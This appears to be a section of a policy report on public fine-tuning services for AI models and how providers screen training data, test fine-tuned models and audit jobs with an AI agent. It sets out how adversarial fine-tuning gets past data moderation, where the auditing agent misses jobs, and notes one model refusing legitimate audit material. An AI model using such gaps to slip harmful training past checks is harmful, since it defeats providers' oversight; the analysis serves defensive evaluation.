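Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own platform, Foundry, where customers can train a newer model than OpenAI's service ever listed. In its May update, Microsoft (2026) announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 had moved to "gated GA" (general availability). Microsoft now supports it as a finished product, with compliance and service guarantees, but offers it by invitation only and tells interested customers to contact their account team.

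If GPT-5 were like Model B, restricting training to approved customers would be one of the right responses. But Microsoft does not explain the restriction or say how it chooses whom to invite. It may be rationing computing power or favouring large accounts rather than checking what customers intend to do, so an invitation is not necessarily evidence that a customer is trustworthy.

Microsoft automatically pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when its cost reaches \$5,000. The pause protects customers from unexpected bills but doesn't cap training, because they can resume the job with no further cost limit. An evaluator who treated \$5,000 as the limit would underestimate what a determined customer could achieve.

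Microsoft has also kept older OpenAI models trainable. In February 2026, it invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data to Foundry, where they could keep training GPT-4o with their existing code. New customers had until 31 March to start. For GPT-4.1, Microsoft planned to allow training until it retires the base model, and to let customers run their trained versions for another year. If OpenAI had been trying to keep dangerous versions of GPT-4.1 out of circulation, closing its own service wouldn't have been enough.

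### Training open models on rented machines

Thinking Machines opened Tinker, its fine-tuning service, to everybody in December 2025 and removed the waiting list. It also added Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model with a trillion parameters. In the announcement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the company described its purpose as enabling builders and researchers to train and customise advanced models, and named no safety test as a condition for adding a model.

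Anyone can download Kimi K2 Thinking and train it without asking, so offering it on Tinker arguably adds little risk. Thinking Machines doesn't make this marginal-risk argument in the announcement.

The argument is fairly good, but it leaves out the hardware needed. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes. Just holding them in memory takes 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and training takes more, though compressed versions need fewer. Attackers could rent the chips elsewhere, but they would have to set up and run the training themselves, whereas Tinker does this for them. In the formula for marginal risk, $A$ should be the score that attackers can actually reach, which may be well below what a skilled team could reach with the published weights.

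The argument is also weaker for Inkling, which customers can train on Tinker too. Thinking Machines made Inkling and chose to publish its weights, so it can't justify the service by saying the weights are already public. The case for offering Inkling training depends on the tests the company ran before the release, which did not establish a full fine-tuned ceiling.

Other companies offer this kind of training. Microsoft provides it for open models in Foundry, where the property company CoStar trained Ministral-3B, a small Mistral model, to run home searches. The cloud company Crusoe launched a similar service in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), a customer chooses an open model, uploads data and downloads the finished weights to run anywhere. After the download, Crusoe can no longer monitor or withdraw the model,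 so an evaluator should treat this service like an open-weight release.

### Whether the public can train a 2026 model

Sawers reports that in May 2026, business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. He doesn't name the versions, and a company that lets customers fine-tune a small model from 2024 may not consider its newest model safe to fine-tune.

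Anyone can train Inkling and Muse Spark Open, two models from 2026, because their weights are publicly available. Among closed models, the newest that either OpenAI or Microsoft lists for fine-tuning is GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and fine-tuning it requires an invitation. Neither company lists GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Customers can train very large open models with little vetting, while OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning access to much older closed ones. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, who thinks customers have split into two groups. A few specialised companies, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, with their own teams and hardware, while most others now improve the prompts and tools around a model instead. If Voss is right, the people who still want to train models are more skilled than the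 average customer of 2023, so evaluators have to match a more capable group.

### Checks on data, models and customers

A hosted service can check a training job at several points, starting with software that screens the customer's data before training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a guide from the GPT-4o period, describes screening for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. If the software finds content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused it. OpenAI screens both the training file and the test file for reinforcement fine-tuning, and accepts up to 50,000 training examples. An evaluator setting a ceiling for that service should plan for a customer who uses all 50,000.

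After training, the provider tests the model before the customer can use it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks it if it produces harmful content too often. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories that the company checks, including harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many examples in any of them.

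These tests check for harmful content and don't measure how well a model could perform a dangerous task. Suppose a customer trains Model B on thousands of failed laboratory experiments, and its score on dangerous troubleshooting rises from 50% to 61%. The data contains nothing violent or hateful, and the trained model still declines openly harmful requests, so it passes every check even though it has crossed the 60% threshold. In Hubinger's terms, the checks mostly test inclination rather than ability, which is what a capability threshold concerns.

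The result of a check can also depend on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tests whether safety results stay the same when only minor details change, such as the random seed or the number of passes through the data. It uses 150 saved versions of two base models trained on two datasets. As the title indicates, fine-tuning made the results less consistent.

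An OpenAI customer reports a similar problem in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on the company's forum. The customer fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini again on data that had previously produced a passing model, using the same settings and random seed, but this time the model failed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. Such inconsistency blocked a model in this case, but it could also let a dangerous one through.

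Once a model is in use, the provider can monitor it and can catch harm that appears only in real requests. For GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to keep running automated safety tests on customers' fine-tuned models and to watch how people used them.

A provider can also vet customers beforehand by checking who they are and why they want to train a model. Under the July rule in OpenAI's wind-down, an organisation instead keeps its access if it has recently used a fine-tuned model, whatever the model is for. A hospital laboratory that had never trained one could not start, however good its reasons. The rule makes sense for winding down a product, but it provides no evidence that the remaining customers are safe.

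Researchers have repeatedly got harmful training jobs past this kind of screening, including on commercial services.

### An agent that audits the training job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested a more thorough check. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, investigate each training job before the customer could use the result. The agent could read the training data, query the model from before and after training, and run 330 harmful prompts. It could also adapt those prompts to whatever it found suspicious in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and any job at or above a chosen score counted as harmful.

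The test covered 13 models that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. Eight had harmful training that basic data moderation had missed. The other five had ordinary training, for example on protein questions or Kashmiri text. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of harmful-model audits in which the agent flagged the model, at three false-alarm rates on the ordinary models.

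| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful prompts | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, both models and adapted prompts | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

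The main result is a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. The agent identified each of the eight harmful jobs with at least one set of tools, though not every time. The largest gain came from letting the agent adapt the prompts, because many of the harmful models behaved well on the standard ones.

The 1% false-alarm rate is much less certain than it looks, because it represents a single audit out of 100 (five ordinary models, each audited 20 times). In the last row, allowing that one false alarm raises detection from 6.2% to 56.2%. Removing only the ability to run code lowers detection from 56.2% to 4.2%, although the two set-ups perform almost equally at a 5% false-alarm rate. A few high scores for ordinary models can force the provider to set the threshold so high that most harmful jobs score below it. A service with thousands of different customers would need a far larger test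 before relying on any of these rates.

Some of the false alarms may also be useful. Ordinary training can accidentally weaken a model's safety, and Egler and colleagues think the agent sometimes detected this. The provider would want to know about such cases even though the customer had done nothing wrong.

Safeguards can also hinder an auditor. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 over Opus 4, a stronger model, because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to engage with some of the material it needed to examine. A provider that wants to audit with its best model may have to run a version with fewer restrictions.

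### What imperfect screening means for the decision

If a service ran 10,000 training jobs a month and ten of them were malicious, the agent would flag about 100 honest jobs and five or six malicious ones at the headline rates. A small team could review those cases by hand, so the agent would be well worth running.

But four or five malicious jobs would still get through each month. If the audits were independent, an attacker with three accounts would have an 82% chance of getting at least one job past the agent. The true chance depends on the attacker's method, since the agent may nearly always catch some kinds of harmful training and nearly always miss others.

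How much this matters depends on the ceiling. With a model like Model A, a malicious customer who passes every check still gets a model below the threshold. With a model like Model B, each malicious job that screening misses may produce a model above the threshold, so an agent that misses 44% of such jobs is poor protection. Because screening is unreliable, the decision to open a service has to depend mainly on whether $F + m$ is below $T$.

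For the same reason, the evaluator shouldn't assume that the provider's filters will keep dangerous training data out. A ceiling measured only with data the filters accept may underestimate what an attacker who knows how to get past them could achieve. The evaluator should credit the filters only afterwards, in a separate argument with its own evidence.

### Who tests models trained for a dangerous task

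Steven Adler reviewed AI companies' public safety reports to find out whether developers measure such ceilings. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he concluded that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task. He praised the commitment but found only limited evidence that OpenAI was keeping it. He thought every leading company should run such tests, and that companies unable or unwilling to do so could still make smaller improvements.

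The review came before OpenAI decided in 2025 to limit this commitment to open-weight releases. OpenAI kept the narrower commitment with gpt-oss. By contrast, the published accounts of the tests on Inkling and Muse Glimmer describe no training on dangerous tasks.

These tests all concern models whose weights the developer was about to publish. OpenAI did try its malicious fine-tuning method on o4-mini, the one model it offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, but it did so to prepare for gpt-oss, and it doesn't mention the result in its guides to the fine-tuning service. Microsoft doesn't cite a fine-tuned score for its decision to offer GPT-5, and neither does Thinking Machines Lab for its decision to open Tinker.

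Adler's readers disagreed about how much to expect. One commenter, whose team helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, recalled warning that the tests would be worse than useless unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. Colleagues had agreed and said they would get to it. Almost three years later, the commenter was sad that fine-tuning still wasn't the norm.

Another commenter objected that nobody can test the most capable version of a model at release, because nobody has made it yet. Adler largely agreed but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

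Hosting partly answers the objection, because the provider holds every version its customers make. OpenAI already runs automated checks on each one. It could add a harmless test of the relevant skill, such as finding errors in ordinary laboratory protocols, and compare customers' scores with that of its own fine-tuned model. If its own version scored 57% and a customer's scored 61%, OpenAI would know that its ceiling was too low while it could still withdraw the model. Microsoft's older guide describes keeping only the verdict on whether a customer can deploy a model, which protects customers' privacy but would discard these scores.
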